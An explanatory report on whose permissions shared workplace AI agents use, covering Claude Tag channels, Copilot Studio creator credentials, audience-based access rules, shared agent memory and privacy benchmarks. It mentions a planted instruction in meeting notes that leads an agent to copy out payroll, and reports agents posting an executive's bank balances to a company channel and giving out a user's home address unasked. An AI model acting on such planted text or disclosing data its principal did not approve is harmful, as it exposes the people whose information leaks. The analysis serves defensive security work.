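The September change let people use their own connections in a channel. A user known as Sébastien, whose online notes are titled *Claude Tag*, dates the announcement to 24 September 2026. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* explains that Claude can use a requester's own connection, such as a calendar or mailbox, for a task that person started, after asking them in a prompt nobody else can see. Requests from other people in the same thread still run with the channel's access, as does any work Claude starts by itself. Anthropic first offered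 this to a limited number of organisations, and Sébastien writes that Anthropic later switched it on for all Team plan customers, with Enterprise customers to follow.

Personal connections add to what the channel can reach, so during one task the requester can draw on the union of the two sets, P(r) ∪ G. The planned check on the requester would have the opposite effect. If Dana has connected her own payroll account, Claude can use payroll and the forecast to answer her question about the analyst, although its reply would still appear in the channel. Chen can still obtain the forecast because the channel's grant hasn't changed.

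### Why one person's rights may not fit

Anthropic gives two reasons why an agent should not always act with the user's permissions. First, agents increasingly work on their own, including on tasks they have scheduled for themselves and on events that occur after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may direct the same work. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging a problem with Claude in a channel, Anthropic argues, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to use.

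An agent can use a person's permissions while that person is away, because token exchange allows the server to issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to obtain new access tokens later. But the agent would hold those permissions while the person isn't watching, and the work might stop if they changed jobs. For a nightly report that belongs to the whole team, giving the agent its own account makes more sense.

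The argument about several people is strongest when they jointly shape one task. Suppose Dana starts an analysis of software costs and Chen then changes its direction. If the agent used Dana's permissions, Chen could steer it into payroll. If it used Chen's, it would lose access to the forecast halfway through. If it used only the permissions they share, it could read only the notes. A single question from Ben avoids this problem because only he directs the work. Girouard therefore recommends deciding case by case, using the requester's permissions when a person asked for the work and the agent's own when nobody did. She also concedes that an agent serving a whole channel usually needs its own identity, and her concession carries some weight because her company sells the alternative. Anthropic moved partway towards this division in September, when it allowed personal connections for a person's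 own requests but not for scheduled work.

### Access through an invitation

The main objection to a shared identity is that people gain access they don't have themselves. Dern (2026), in *Claude Tag*, imagines a private channel for the launch of a billing feature, where Claude can query the product database and read two code repositories. Someone from marketing who has never had access to either joins the channel. She can now ask Claude how many business accounts signed up last week, or ask for the source code, including any passwords or keys that developers have left in it. After the launch the channel goes quiet, but Claude's access remains until an administrator removes it. Dern concludes that inviting someone to a Slack channel now also gives them access to whatever Claude can reach from it.

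Tenable describes the same arrangement more mildly, saying that the invitation grants no new permissions because the administrator has already set what Claude can reach and the newcomer only gains the ability to direct it. The newcomer can get the database figures either way, but the distinction helps show which decision a company should review. Adding a person or a connection can expose data, so Tenable recommends checking the members and the access bundle together. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Tenable, warns against attaching powerful credentials to public channels, which anyone can usually join.

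Critics also object that the access is permanent. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* argues that a channel-level check is too coarse, because nothing evaluates whether a particular action for a particular user should go ahead at that moment. It proposes that the agent hold no valid credentials between tasks.

These critics have a commercial interest. Dern works in product marketing at Oasis Security, which sells software to manage agents' credentials and issue temporary ones, and Curity sells identity software. But Anthropic itself states that a member without access to a repository can have Claude read it if the channel allows this, so the central fact doesn't depend on the critics. Their interest is a better reason to be cautious about their views on how serious the problem is and whether solving it takes another product. Dern's case is hypothetical, and the company in it could have avoided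 the exposure by keeping the database and code out of a channel that marketing staff would join.

A shared identity also restricts people. Tenable points out that someone acting through Claude in a channel can't bring their own privileges, so Claude can write only where an administrator has chosen. This had no exceptions until personal connections arrived. Anthropic had also argued in June that a shared channel could never give access to someone's private documents because no personal credentials were involved. That assurance now depends on Claude using a person's connections only for that person's requests, and on what the person lets it post. It may not have fully held even before September, because Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, the channel reused the login of the administrator who had connected them.

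### The choice in other products

Other workplace products mostly use the requester's permissions. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports Microsoft's rule that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office software assistant, shows users only company data they already have permission to view.

| Product and setting | Permissions used | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag in a channel | The agent's own, set for the workspace or channel | Anthropic |
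| Claude Tag in a channel, with personal connections | The agent's own, plus the requester's for that person's task | Anthropic |
| Claude Tag in a direct message | The requester's | Anthropic |
| Claude Code in Slack, a coding agent | The requester's | Anthropic |
| Claude's ordinary connectors | The requester's | Anthropic |
| Slack's GitHub, Jira and Asana apps | The requester's | Tenable |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The requester's | John |

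Where people use a product doesn't determine whose permissions it uses. When someone types a GitHub command in a Slack channel, Slack's app uses that person's GitHub token and sees only what that person can see, even though others are present. Claude Code also works under the account of whoever called on it. Both take commands from one identifiable person, the case in which the requester's permissions work best. Claude Tag also has to handle tasks that a group directs or that run unattended. The entry for Copilot covers its answers to individual employees, and agents that companies build for themselves on Microsoft's software may follow other rules.

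### Files shared too widely

If the agent uses the requester's permissions, it can't give Chen a file that he couldn't open himself, but it can still give him one that he can open only because someone made a mistake. John's article starts from a comedy sketch, posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

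Brenda is fictional, but the events in the sketch could happen without any failure of Copilot's permission rule. Microsoft calls excessive sharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot. Employees can often open far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Suppose Dana saves a salary summary on a site that all staff can read. P(Ben) now includes the summary, whether or not Dana meant it to. When Ben asks the agent about staffing costs, it searches everything he may read and includes the salaries in its answer, even though every check of his permissions worked correctly.

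Ben could have found the file before the company had an agent, but only if he knew it existed or spent hours looking. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious employees, whereas agents don't get tired or frustrated. He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no figures, and Zenity sells software to monitor agents, so his account is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

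The joint rule helps only if the company keeps the overshared site out of G. Otherwise the salary summary is in both sets and therefore in their intersection. Microsoft publishes a guide to finding and correcting excessive sharing. Correcting it reduces P(r), which also protects the files from employees who search by hand. Limits on the agent can fail even when users' permissions are correct. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a programming error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential in users' own sent and draft folders, despite policies that were supposed to block this. The failure was in the limit on Copilot, since the users were entitled to read those emails.

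## What happens when a shared agent runs on its creator's credentials?

Employees also build agents for each other, and the tools in such an agent may run on its creator's login. The agent then acts with the creator's permissions, not the requester's or its own, and the creator may not know that the conversation is taking place.

### Dana's budget helper

Suppose Dana is tired of answering budget questions and builds a helper in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for making agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls the creator the "maker", or the "author" in older documentation. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* describes the procedure, which for Dana could go like this:

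1. Dana adds one tool for the payroll system and another for the forecast. Each uses a connector, a link to an outside service, and she signs in to both with her own account.
2. In each tool's settings, under "Credentials to use", she selects "Maker-provided credentials".
3. She publishes the helper in Microsoft Teams and shares it with Ben and Chen.
4. Ben asks what the company pays its analysts. The model requests the payroll tool, and Copilot Studio runs the query with Dana's login.
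5. The payroll system confirms that Dana may read salaries and returns them, and the helper shows them to Ben.

With end-user credentials, Copilot Studio would have asked Ben to sign in to payroll himself at step 4, and payroll would have denied him access.

Let c be the creator and T the set of things the connected tools can reach. The effective permissions are then

E = P(c) ∩ T

and the requester doesn't appear in the formula. With T = {payroll, forecast}, Ben gains payroll, while Chen gains both payroll and the forecast. This differs from an agent with its own permissions, because there an administrator decides what the agent should be able to reach. Here nobody has decided that. If the payroll system later lets Dana see executive bonuses, the helper's users may be able to see them too.

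The payroll system's log for that morning might read:

```
time    account   action   records
10:02   Dana      read     salaries, finance
10:41   Dana      read     salaries, analysts
11:15   Dana      read     salaries, engineering
```

Dana made the first query herself, Ben's question caused the second, and Chen's caused the third. All three look alike because the payroll system received Dana's credential each time. In its training material on automatically triggered agents, Microsoft warns creators that everything happens "as you", even when other people use the agent. To find out who asked, the company would have to match the query times against Copilot Studio's records, if it kept them.

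If a shared agent has a tool that can change data, its users may also be able to get around approval rules. Many companies require one employee to submit an expense and another to approve it. If Dana's helper can approve expenses, Ben can submit a claim and have the helper approve it, and the log will show two different people, as the rule requires. Microsoft warns in a February 2026 security post that creator credentials weaken this separation of duties.

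Planted instructions also become more dangerous. If Dana also connects the meeting notes, Gia's hidden instruction to copy out payroll succeeds even when Chen asks for the summary, because the helper uses Dana's login. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that an agent can reach whatever its creator can, which is often far more than the people using it can reach.

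### The default depends on the tool

Microsoft's February post seems to give conflicting answers on whether Dana had to choose this setting or could have had it by default. It says that Copilot Studio sets tools to use end-user credentials by default, but also that creators may use their own because this is "the default setting of certain tools". A May 2026 copy of the post contains only the second statement, so Microsoft probably added the first later without revising the rest. Both statements can be true if end-user credentials are the usual default and certain tools are exceptions.

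Security companies make a broader claim. Maxwell-Stewart and Obsidian Security both say that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials for a tool's connection by default. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* says only that the service "often" selects them.

In Microsoft's documentation, the default credentials depend on the tool. Connectors and flows, which are automated sequences of steps, use the end user's credentials by default. StackOne, which writes about tools for connecting agents, reports that Microsoft's documentation gives the same default for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. But Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* lists the creator's credentials as the default for computer use, in which the agent operates a Windows machine with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Event triggers, which start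 an agent when a file arrives or at a set time, can use only the creator's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*.

| Tool | Default credentials | Source and date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and flows | The requester's | Microsoft, January 2026; Microsoft, February 2026 |
| MCP tools | The requester's | Microsoft, January 2026, as reported by StackOne |
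| Computer use | The creator's | Microsoft, March 2026; Microsoft, April 2026 |
| Event triggers | The creator's, with no alternative | Microsoft, May 2026; Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, June 2026 |

The security companies' broad claim is therefore right about computer use and event triggers, but it doesn't fit the 2026 documentation for connectors, flows and MCP tools. The computer use entry describes a preview version, and Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* dates the general release to May 2026.

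A small piece of independent evidence supports what Microsoft says about ordinary tools. Duffy (2026), a creator who posted on Microsoft's support forum in January, wanted colleagues to receive ServiceNow data through his own read-only access. He had to find the setting and change it to "Maker-provided credentials", which would have been unnecessary if that were the default.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "default". A tool can start with end-user credentials while the company's settings still let creators switch to their own, as Copilot Studio's do unless an administrator changes them. If Dana switches a connector to her own credentials, a security scan warns her before she publishes, but she can still publish.

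### The administrator's switch

Administrators can take this choice away from creators. Microsoft describes a setting that allows end-user credentials, creator credentials, or both, which is the default. It applies to an environment, which is a container for a set of agents and their data, or to a group of environments. If an administrator allows only end-user credentials, every tool of every agent in that environment switches to them immediately, including the tools of agents already in use. The next time Ben starts a conversation with Dana's helper, it asks him to sign in to payroll.

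Microsoft has repeatedly postponed the release of a setting that blocks maker-provided credentials. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of enforced end-user authentication at its Build 2025 conference. Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* reproduced a notice that set general availability for 19 September 2025. Itelio republished later notices that changed the date to 30 October 2025 and then 25 August 2026. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), still listed the feature as "in development" that summer. Microsoft's documentation already explains how to use the setting, but a planned date doesn't prove a full release, so administrators should check whether they have the setting and what it allows.

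Blocking creator credentials has a serious drawback. Each tool call then needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. If Dana's helper were also set to compare spending with the forecast at six every Monday morning, nobody would be there to sign in, and the report would never arrive. Tools can fail even when a user is present, because some channels don't support user sign-in for them. Microsoft lists the mobile app as one of these channels, so a tool that needs a login would presumably stop working there too.

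The setting applies to whole environments, so a company could keep its unattended agents in one environment and block creator credentials in the others. It would then have to restrict who can talk to the unattended agents, because Microsoft warns that users of an agent with event triggers may be able to get data through the creator's login, even though the triggers are meant to run without users.

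Microsoft has also planned triggers that use end users' credentials. D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* carried a notice scheduling them for 2 June 2025, but a year later Microsoft's documentation still said only the creator's credentials would work. A newer notice, republished by itelio, scheduled a public preview for 30 July 2026. Such a trigger could run the Monday report for Ben with his own rights. But the documentation for the administrator's switch says all triggers must involve an active user, so it is unclear whether a company could use the switch and these triggers together.

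A second planned control would interfere less with creators' work. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a Copilot Studio feature that would detect agents that rely on their creators' credentials and stop people from sharing them. Dana could still use a helper that runs on her login for her own questions, but she couldn't share it with Ben. Microsoft planned a preview for July 2026 and general availability for September.

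### How common this is

The available figures don't show how many shared agents run on a creator's login. Obsidian Security says 90% of AI agents in companies' online software have excessive permissions, and blames creator credentials for keeping the number that high. But an agent can have excessive permissions for many reasons, including a badly configured account of its own, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents use a creator's login. Maxwell-Stewart says "most organizations" give agents more access than they realise, but provides no count. Microsoft lists creator credentials among ten common mistakes its security team sees, but doesn't say how often the team sees this one.

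These sources also illustrate the harm with invented examples rather than documented breaches. BeyondTrust describes a bot that answers questions about Jira, a system for tracking work, and is open to everyone in a company's Slack workspace. Outside contractors who can normally enter only a few channels could then query Jira through the creator's account. Microsoft describes a help desk agent that a support employee connects to a company database and then lets people use without logging in. Both examples follow directly from how the setting works, so the exposure is plausible.

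Much the same arrangement exists outside Copilot Studio. Tenable found that a Claude Tag channel reused an administrator's login for services such as Google Drive.

A company can count its own cases with ready-made searches that Microsoft supplies for its Defender security software. They list published agents that use creator authentication, MCP tools that use creator credentials, and creator-authenticated connections that have gone unused. Someone still has to compare the creator's access rights with those of the agent's users, because an agent used only by its creator doesn't give anyone extra access.

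### When the creator leaves or changes jobs

Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" if its owner, the employee responsible for it, has left the organisation or no longer has an active account. Such an agent may keep answering users and reading data, with nobody to update it or notice that its access is no longer appropriate.

When Dana leaves, whether her helper keeps working depends on its connections. If the payroll system relies on her company account, the helper should lose access to payroll when IT disables that account, though a token issued earlier may work until it expires. If she connected an outside service with a separate account or a fixed key, disabling her company account may not cut off the helper's access to that service. The helper could then fail on some questions and still answer others with a former employee's access rights.

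A change of job is harder to detect. Suppose Dana moves to the sales department. If the company promptly removes her payroll access, the helper breaks for everyone who depends on it, including people entitled to the data. If the company forgets, the helper continues to disclose salaries using access she had for her old job. Microsoft's search for orphaned agents looks for disabled owners, so it would presumably miss Dana, whose account is still active.

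Microsoft advises administrators to review their inventory of agents, assign new owners to the useful ones, and quarantine or retire the rest. An unused agent still needs attention because people can call it while it remains published. If Ben takes over Dana's helper, he should also replace the login behind each tool. Otherwise, he could be responsible for an agent that still acts as Dana.

### When a shared login is reasonable

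Microsoft considers creator credentials acceptable for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code or fetching a weather forecast. Every user is allowed to see that information, so the tool doesn't need to check who is asking. A personal login still makes the tool dependent on its creator's employment, which the employer can avoid by using a service account.

365community.online's *Secure Your MCP Server with Service Principal Authentication for Copilot Studio* shows how to connect a shared agent to a tool without using an employee's personal rights. The creator gives the connection a service principal, which is an account for a program in Microsoft's identity system, and then selects "Maker provided". Users see no login prompt. reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* recommends keeping the privileges of any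 unattended agent's credentials to a minimum, monitoring their use and replacing the secrets regularly.

Such an account exposes nothing new if everyone who can reach the agent is already entitled to everything the account can do. For a service account s and a helper that serves Ben and Chen, the condition is

P(s) ⊆ P(Ben) ∩ P(Chen)

where the sign ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. With the rights they have now, the account could read only the notes. But the company could decide that both may know the monthly salary total for each department, and have the payroll system give the account those totals and nothing else. Ben could then get a useful answer without a payroll login of his own, which might have shown him more. The totals need some care too, because in a department with one employee the total is that person's salary.

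Dana could get a similar result with her own login if the payroll tool ran only one fixed query for totals. T would then be narrow, while P(Dana) would stay broad. But the protection would depend on how she configured the tool, and a later edit could expose the rest of payroll. With the service account, the payroll system itself rejects requests for anything beyond the totals.

Duffy's read-only access prevents his colleagues from changing anything in ServiceNow through his agent, but it satisfies the condition only if they are themselves allowed to read every record the agent can retrieve.

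Microsoft says the administrator's switch blocks every kind of stored credential, including API keys, so it would apparently disable the narrow service account along with Dana's personal login. A company that relies on narrow service accounts would have to leave creator credentials available in at least one environment and check which account each tool uses there.

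## Who may see the agent's answer?

When Ben asks in the budget channel how travel spending compares with the forecast, the agent can look up the answer with his permissions, because he is allowed to read the forecast. But it replies in the channel, so Chen and Gia also see a figure that neither of them is allowed to look up. The finance system correctly checked Ben's permissions, but it had no information about who would read the reply.

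*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a similar scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. An agent uses the finance chief's login in a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's answer reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel. Kolhe wants the software to work out, before the agent retrieves anything, who will read the answer.

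### The audience rule

Under this rule, an answer may contain only what every member of the audience may see. With P again standing for what a person may read, the condition for the budget channel is

sources of the answer ⊆ P(Dana) ∩ P(Ben) ∩ P(Chen) ∩ P(Gia) = {notes}

The agent can therefore use only the notes in the channel, and it can't answer Ben's question there at all.

The audience rule limits what the agent may post, but the company still has to choose whose permissions the agent uses to retrieve data. An administrator can aim for much the same result by restricting a Claude Tag channel to what its least-privileged member may read, but that setting stays fixed until someone changes it. Software can recalculate the audience rule for every answer.

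Kolhe recommends applying the rule before retrieval, by giving the agent a token that covers only the common set, so payroll data never enters the context. The usual alternative is software that scans a finished reply for sensitive data, but it has to recognise a salary after the model has reworded it. Limiting access early also prevents answers that Dana would happily share, such as "yes, there is room in the budget".

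*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for much the same rule. It says ordinary software should enforce the rule, because existing defences can't guarantee that data stays with the right people. The software would check the rights of every "active participant", defined as any user involved in the interaction. In a chat channel, that has to include Gia, even if she never writes anything. The paper also warns that access lists can be wrong, and a file shared too widely by mistake would pass the audience rule too.

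Kolhe's evidence for the problem is weaker than his argument. He cites four security flaws from 2025, but none involved colleagues reading an answer in a channel. In three of them the data went to an attacker's server, and the fourth is the ServiceNow impersonation flaw. The scenario with the finance chief is hypothetical. Kolhe also works on agent security at Okta, which sells this kind of control.

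### Bank balances in a company channel

Shane Mac, who runs the startup XMTP Labs, used Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI. One of his two agents, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to the company's Slack. In 2026 an employee alerted him to a message in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. Katherine Bindley reported the case for the Wall Street Journal, and Mint carries her report as *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*.

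Other executives could see the figures for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relies on the German magazine t3n and Mac's own post. The finance agent was supposed to send Mac a private monthly summary. It had no access to Slack, but it could communicate with the agent that did.

Explanations for the post differ. According to Heute, the second agent chose the executives' channel as a sensible place for a report from something called "CFO", and Mac wrote that nobody had asked for the post. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes a later post in which Mac said the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Both explanations could be true, but the exact cause remains uncertain because all of this comes from Mac, his agents or the company that makes them, and an agent's account of its own behaviour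 is itself generated text.

Whatever the cause, checking the requester's permissions would not have prevented the post, because Mac may read his own bank balance. The audience rule would have blocked it, because his colleagues may not read that balance. But applying that rule would have required a record that the text came from a bank account. If the finance agent passed on the figures in an ordinary message, the second agent had no such record.

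### Private replies, redaction and consent

Dana's question about whether the budget has room for another analyst needs payroll and the forecast. Assume again that the agent can reach every system. The company has several ways to handle the reply:

| Reply | Readers | What it can draw on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the channel, under the audience rule | All four | Notes | It can't answer the question |
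| Private reply | Dana | Payroll, forecast, notes | The others don't learn the answer |
| Redacted reply in the channel | All four | Notes, plus whatever the redaction leaves in | What remains may give away the rest |
| Reply in the channel after consent | All four | Whatever the data owner releases | Someone has to be available and judge correctly |

A private reply gives the most information to the person who asked, and it should probably be the default when the channel's common set is too small. Dana can still post the result herself, in which case the decision to share it is made by a person who knows the others. The drawback for the group is that if Ben and Chen ask related questions and also get private replies, each of them works from different figures and nobody can correct a mistake in front of the others.

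A redacted answer can still reveal the fact it was meant to protect. In one question from *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that share one memory among several people, a family member asks whether a patient has a dermatology chart or one for a sexually transmitted infection. One system labelled its answer as redacted and left out the details, but confirmed that the chart concerned such an infection.

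Consent can justify a disclosure if the person giving it has authority over the information. Ben may read the forecast, but that doesn't entitle him to release it to an outside contractor. Dana, who is responsible for the forecast, could approve sharing one sentence about travel spending without giving Gia access to the file. Salaries are harder because an employee may object to a disclosure that the finance director has approved.

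### An audience that changes

Suppose Dana and Ben have a channel to themselves, where the agent may quote the forecast. A month later, a contractor who isn't allowed to see the forecast joins the channel. The contractor can now read all the agent's earlier answers, even though each one followed the rule when the agent posted it. To prevent this, the company could hide earlier messages from new members, or the agent could post a link to the forecast instead of the figure, so that the finance system checks each reader's rights when they open it. In a public channel, it is safest to assume that the audience includes everyone who could join.

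People may also leave partway through a meeting. In 2024 the transcription service Otter.ai automatically emailed the engineer Alex Bilzerian the whole transcript of a video meeting with some investors. OODA Loop's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024) reports that it included the investors' conversation after he logged off, in which they discussed their firm's strategic failures and "cooked metrics". He ended the deal. A better rule would have given each participant only the part of the transcript for the time they attended.

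The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Otter answered that users control who receives their transcripts and can turn off automatic sharing. That may well be true, but this control depends on someone remembering the setting when a guest leaves the call.

It is almost impossible to predict who will eventually read an email. If the agent sends Ben the travel figures and he forwards them to Gia, the disclosure is Ben's decision, and no check at the time of sending could have prevented it. But if Ben copies Gia into the thread and the agent replies to everyone, the agent itself would send Gia the forecast, because replies usually include the earlier messages below the new text. Before replying, the agent has to check both the new text and the quoted messages against every recipient, including each person on any mailing list.

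### Facts that nobody quotes

An answer can disclose a number without containing it. Suppose Gia knows that the company pays an analyst between 40,000 and 72,000 dollars. She asks the agent whether 56,000 would cover the salary, and a yes or no halves the range. After n well-chosen questions, the width of the range is

32,000 / 2ⁿ

and five questions bring it down to 1,000 dollars. A filter that searches replies for salary figures would find nothing to remove. The audience rule stops this if the software applies it to the sources behind an answer, because even the word "no" depends on payroll. Applied only to the wording, the rule lets all five answers through.

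In *GateMem*'s medical tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, access control failures often came from indirect inference, confusion between patients, and requests by clinicians not assigned to the case, and less often from blunt requests for forbidden data. A refusal can also leak information. If the agent tells a channel that it can't discuss the restructuring there, everyone in the channel learns that there is a restructuring.

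### What the rule costs

Adding a member can shrink the set of documents that everyone may read, but never enlarge it. Suppose each member may read any given document with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All n members may then read about 0.9ⁿ of the documents, which is 35% for ten people and 0.5% for fifty. Real permissions overlap far more because companies grant them to whole departments, so the set usually shrinks more slowly. But adding a single outside guest can remove nearly every document from it.

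In the budget channel, the rule leaves the agent only one of the four items to share. Ben's question, Dana's question and any question from Chen about the code would all need private replies, so the agent would contribute little to the conversation. A company can partly fix this by preparing facts for a wider audience, such as monthly departmental totals. For a channel of several hundred people, a small approved collection like that is probably more useful than a rule that nearly always leaves nothing to share.

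### Memory as a delayed answer

Suppose Dana tells the agent in a direct message that the company will freeze hiring in March. A week later, Chen asks in the channel whether he should interview a candidate, and the agent advises him to wait because of the freeze. The agent has made no improper query, but by repeating something it had stored, it has shared what Dana told it with everyone in Chen's conversation.

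*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current systems of cooperating agents either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents agents from learning from one another. It calls access lists for written memories a natural but unexplored solution, but *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a version of this.

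Their system keeps two changing lists of permissions, which they draw as graphs. One records which users may call which agents, and the other which agents may use which resources, such as a database. Each stored fragment of memory carries a record of where it came from. When user u calls agent a at time t, the agent may draw on

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

A(m) is the set of agents that helped produce fragment m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call now. R(m) is the set of resources behind the fragment, and R(a, t) is the set that agent a may use now. Because the check happens when the agent reads the memory, withdrawing a permission also blocks access to older fragments that depended on it. When a fragment is written, a separate policy determines whether it goes into a shared store or a private one that only its original user can draw on. That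 policy can also remove names or other details before the fragment is stored.

Suppose the company splits the budget agent into a finance agent, which uses payroll and the forecast, and an engineering agent, which uses the code and the notes. Ben asks the finance agent about the forecast, and it stores the result. Dana can benefit from that stored result because she may call the finance agent, but Chen can't, because Chen may call only the engineering agent.

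The formula protects payroll less well. If Dana's salary query leaves a fragment in the shared store, Ben can receive it, because he may call the finance agent and that agent may use payroll. The formula does not require that Ben himself be allowed to read payroll. If one agent served the whole channel, the formula would not distinguish between the channel's members. Dana's remark about the hiring freeze is also a problem. She typed it herself, so it came from no resource, R(m) is empty, and the second condition always holds. In both cases the protection depends on the policy that sorts fragments into private and shared. A company could close the payroll gap by also requiring R(m) to lie within the common set of the current audience, but the hiring freeze would still need a label listing who may know about it.

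Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o in three settings. In the first, five users with full access asked overlapping questions. Shared memory cut resource use by up to 61%, and accuracy stayed above 90%. In the second, four business roles had unequal rights. Sharing again reduced calls, but the questions had no reference answers, so the test didn't measure accuracy. In the third, the researchers granted permissions step by step and then revoked them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources their permissions allowed.

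These results are good evidence that sharing saves work, but much weaker evidence about leaks, because the largest saving came from the setting in which nobody had information to keep private. The paper claims provable adherence to its policies, but its limitations section says the models can still cause occasional breaches.

Newer work measures leaks directly. *GateMem* has 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 test questions. The assistant knows who is asking and what the policy is. The benchmark then checks whether it answers legitimate questions, withholds what the person may not know, and stops using information after someone has asked it to forget. These are the office results for GPT-5.4:

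| Memory method | Correct answers to legitimate questions | Access violations | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in the context | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Search without access rules | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |

Adding access rules to the search cut violations by a third without reducing correct answers. In the medical setting, however, the same change cut violations from 25.0% to 10.9% but also cut correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%. The same model with the entire history answered 91.4% correctly, with 10.4% violations. No method was best in every setting. The questions include deliberate attempts to extract secrets, and the violation count includes cases in which the assistant merely failed to choose a restrictive response, so the results do not imply that a third of ordinary office requests would end in a leak. But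 the assistant answered one identified person at a time, which is easier than judging what a whole channel may see.

Two other designs restrict what enters the shared store. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) shares task settings, generated code and version records with colleagues, but never the conversations behind them. Dana's remark about hiring would stay out unless somebody wrote it into the settings. *AIM* (2026) uses a language model to classify each memory as private or shared, then enforces that classification in the search index, before anything reaches the answering model. The enforcement is sound in principle, but it protects the hiring freeze only if the classifier marks it as private.

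*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested shared memory on invented users and warns that the low leakage it found doesn't justify deployment without access control and a privacy review. It also calls for consent before a system shares what it learned from someone, and for a way to inspect and delete that information. Deletion may be hard to guarantee. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says of personal agents that a user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen (KSAT, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026).

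### Norms that access rights leave out

The audience rule either permits or forbids each reader to see a piece of information. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, the test is instead whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. The theory describes each flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the transmission principle). *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework for reasoning about expectations of how information should flow.

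Suppose Chen told the team about his medical leave in May so that they could arrange cover, and the meeting notes mention it. Gia asks the agent why the software release slipped, and it tells her about his leave. All four people may read the notes, so the answer satisfies the audience rule, but Chen disclosed his leave for a different purpose. The rule can also block an appropriate answer. Gia is not allowed to read the forecast, so the agent could not use it to tell her how much money remains for her own contract, though a company would normally tell a contractor this.

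The terms on which an agent shares information matter even when the information and the recipient are ordinary. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to KSAT, Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer his home address, and the buyer arrived late at night while Robb knew nothing about it. Sellers often give buyers their address, but Robb had not decided to share his.

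Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested whether workplace agents respect such norms. In each of 125 simulated tasks, the agent searched a user's emails, chats and meetings and then wrote to a recipient. By default it could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that it should have kept back. Some results:

| Model | Tasks with at least one improper disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items conveyed |
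|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

Among the nine models, those that conveyed more of what the recipient needed also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations largely because it left out almost half of the useful content. But the correlation was moderate (about 0.4). GPT-5 conveyed nearly as much as Grok-3 with about half the violations, so models can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

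Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally leaked less to people outside the company. In the budget channel, that would mean more caution towards Gia than towards Dana, which is sensible but limited. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce leaks. The models tested are now old, with GPT-5 the newest from OpenAI. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels only 82.5% to 95% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

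Fu and colleagues also gave every message a single recipient. In the channel, the agent would have to judge whether all four people may see each item, and a wrong judgement about one of them would be enough to disclose it.

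## How can one person's message expose another person's data?

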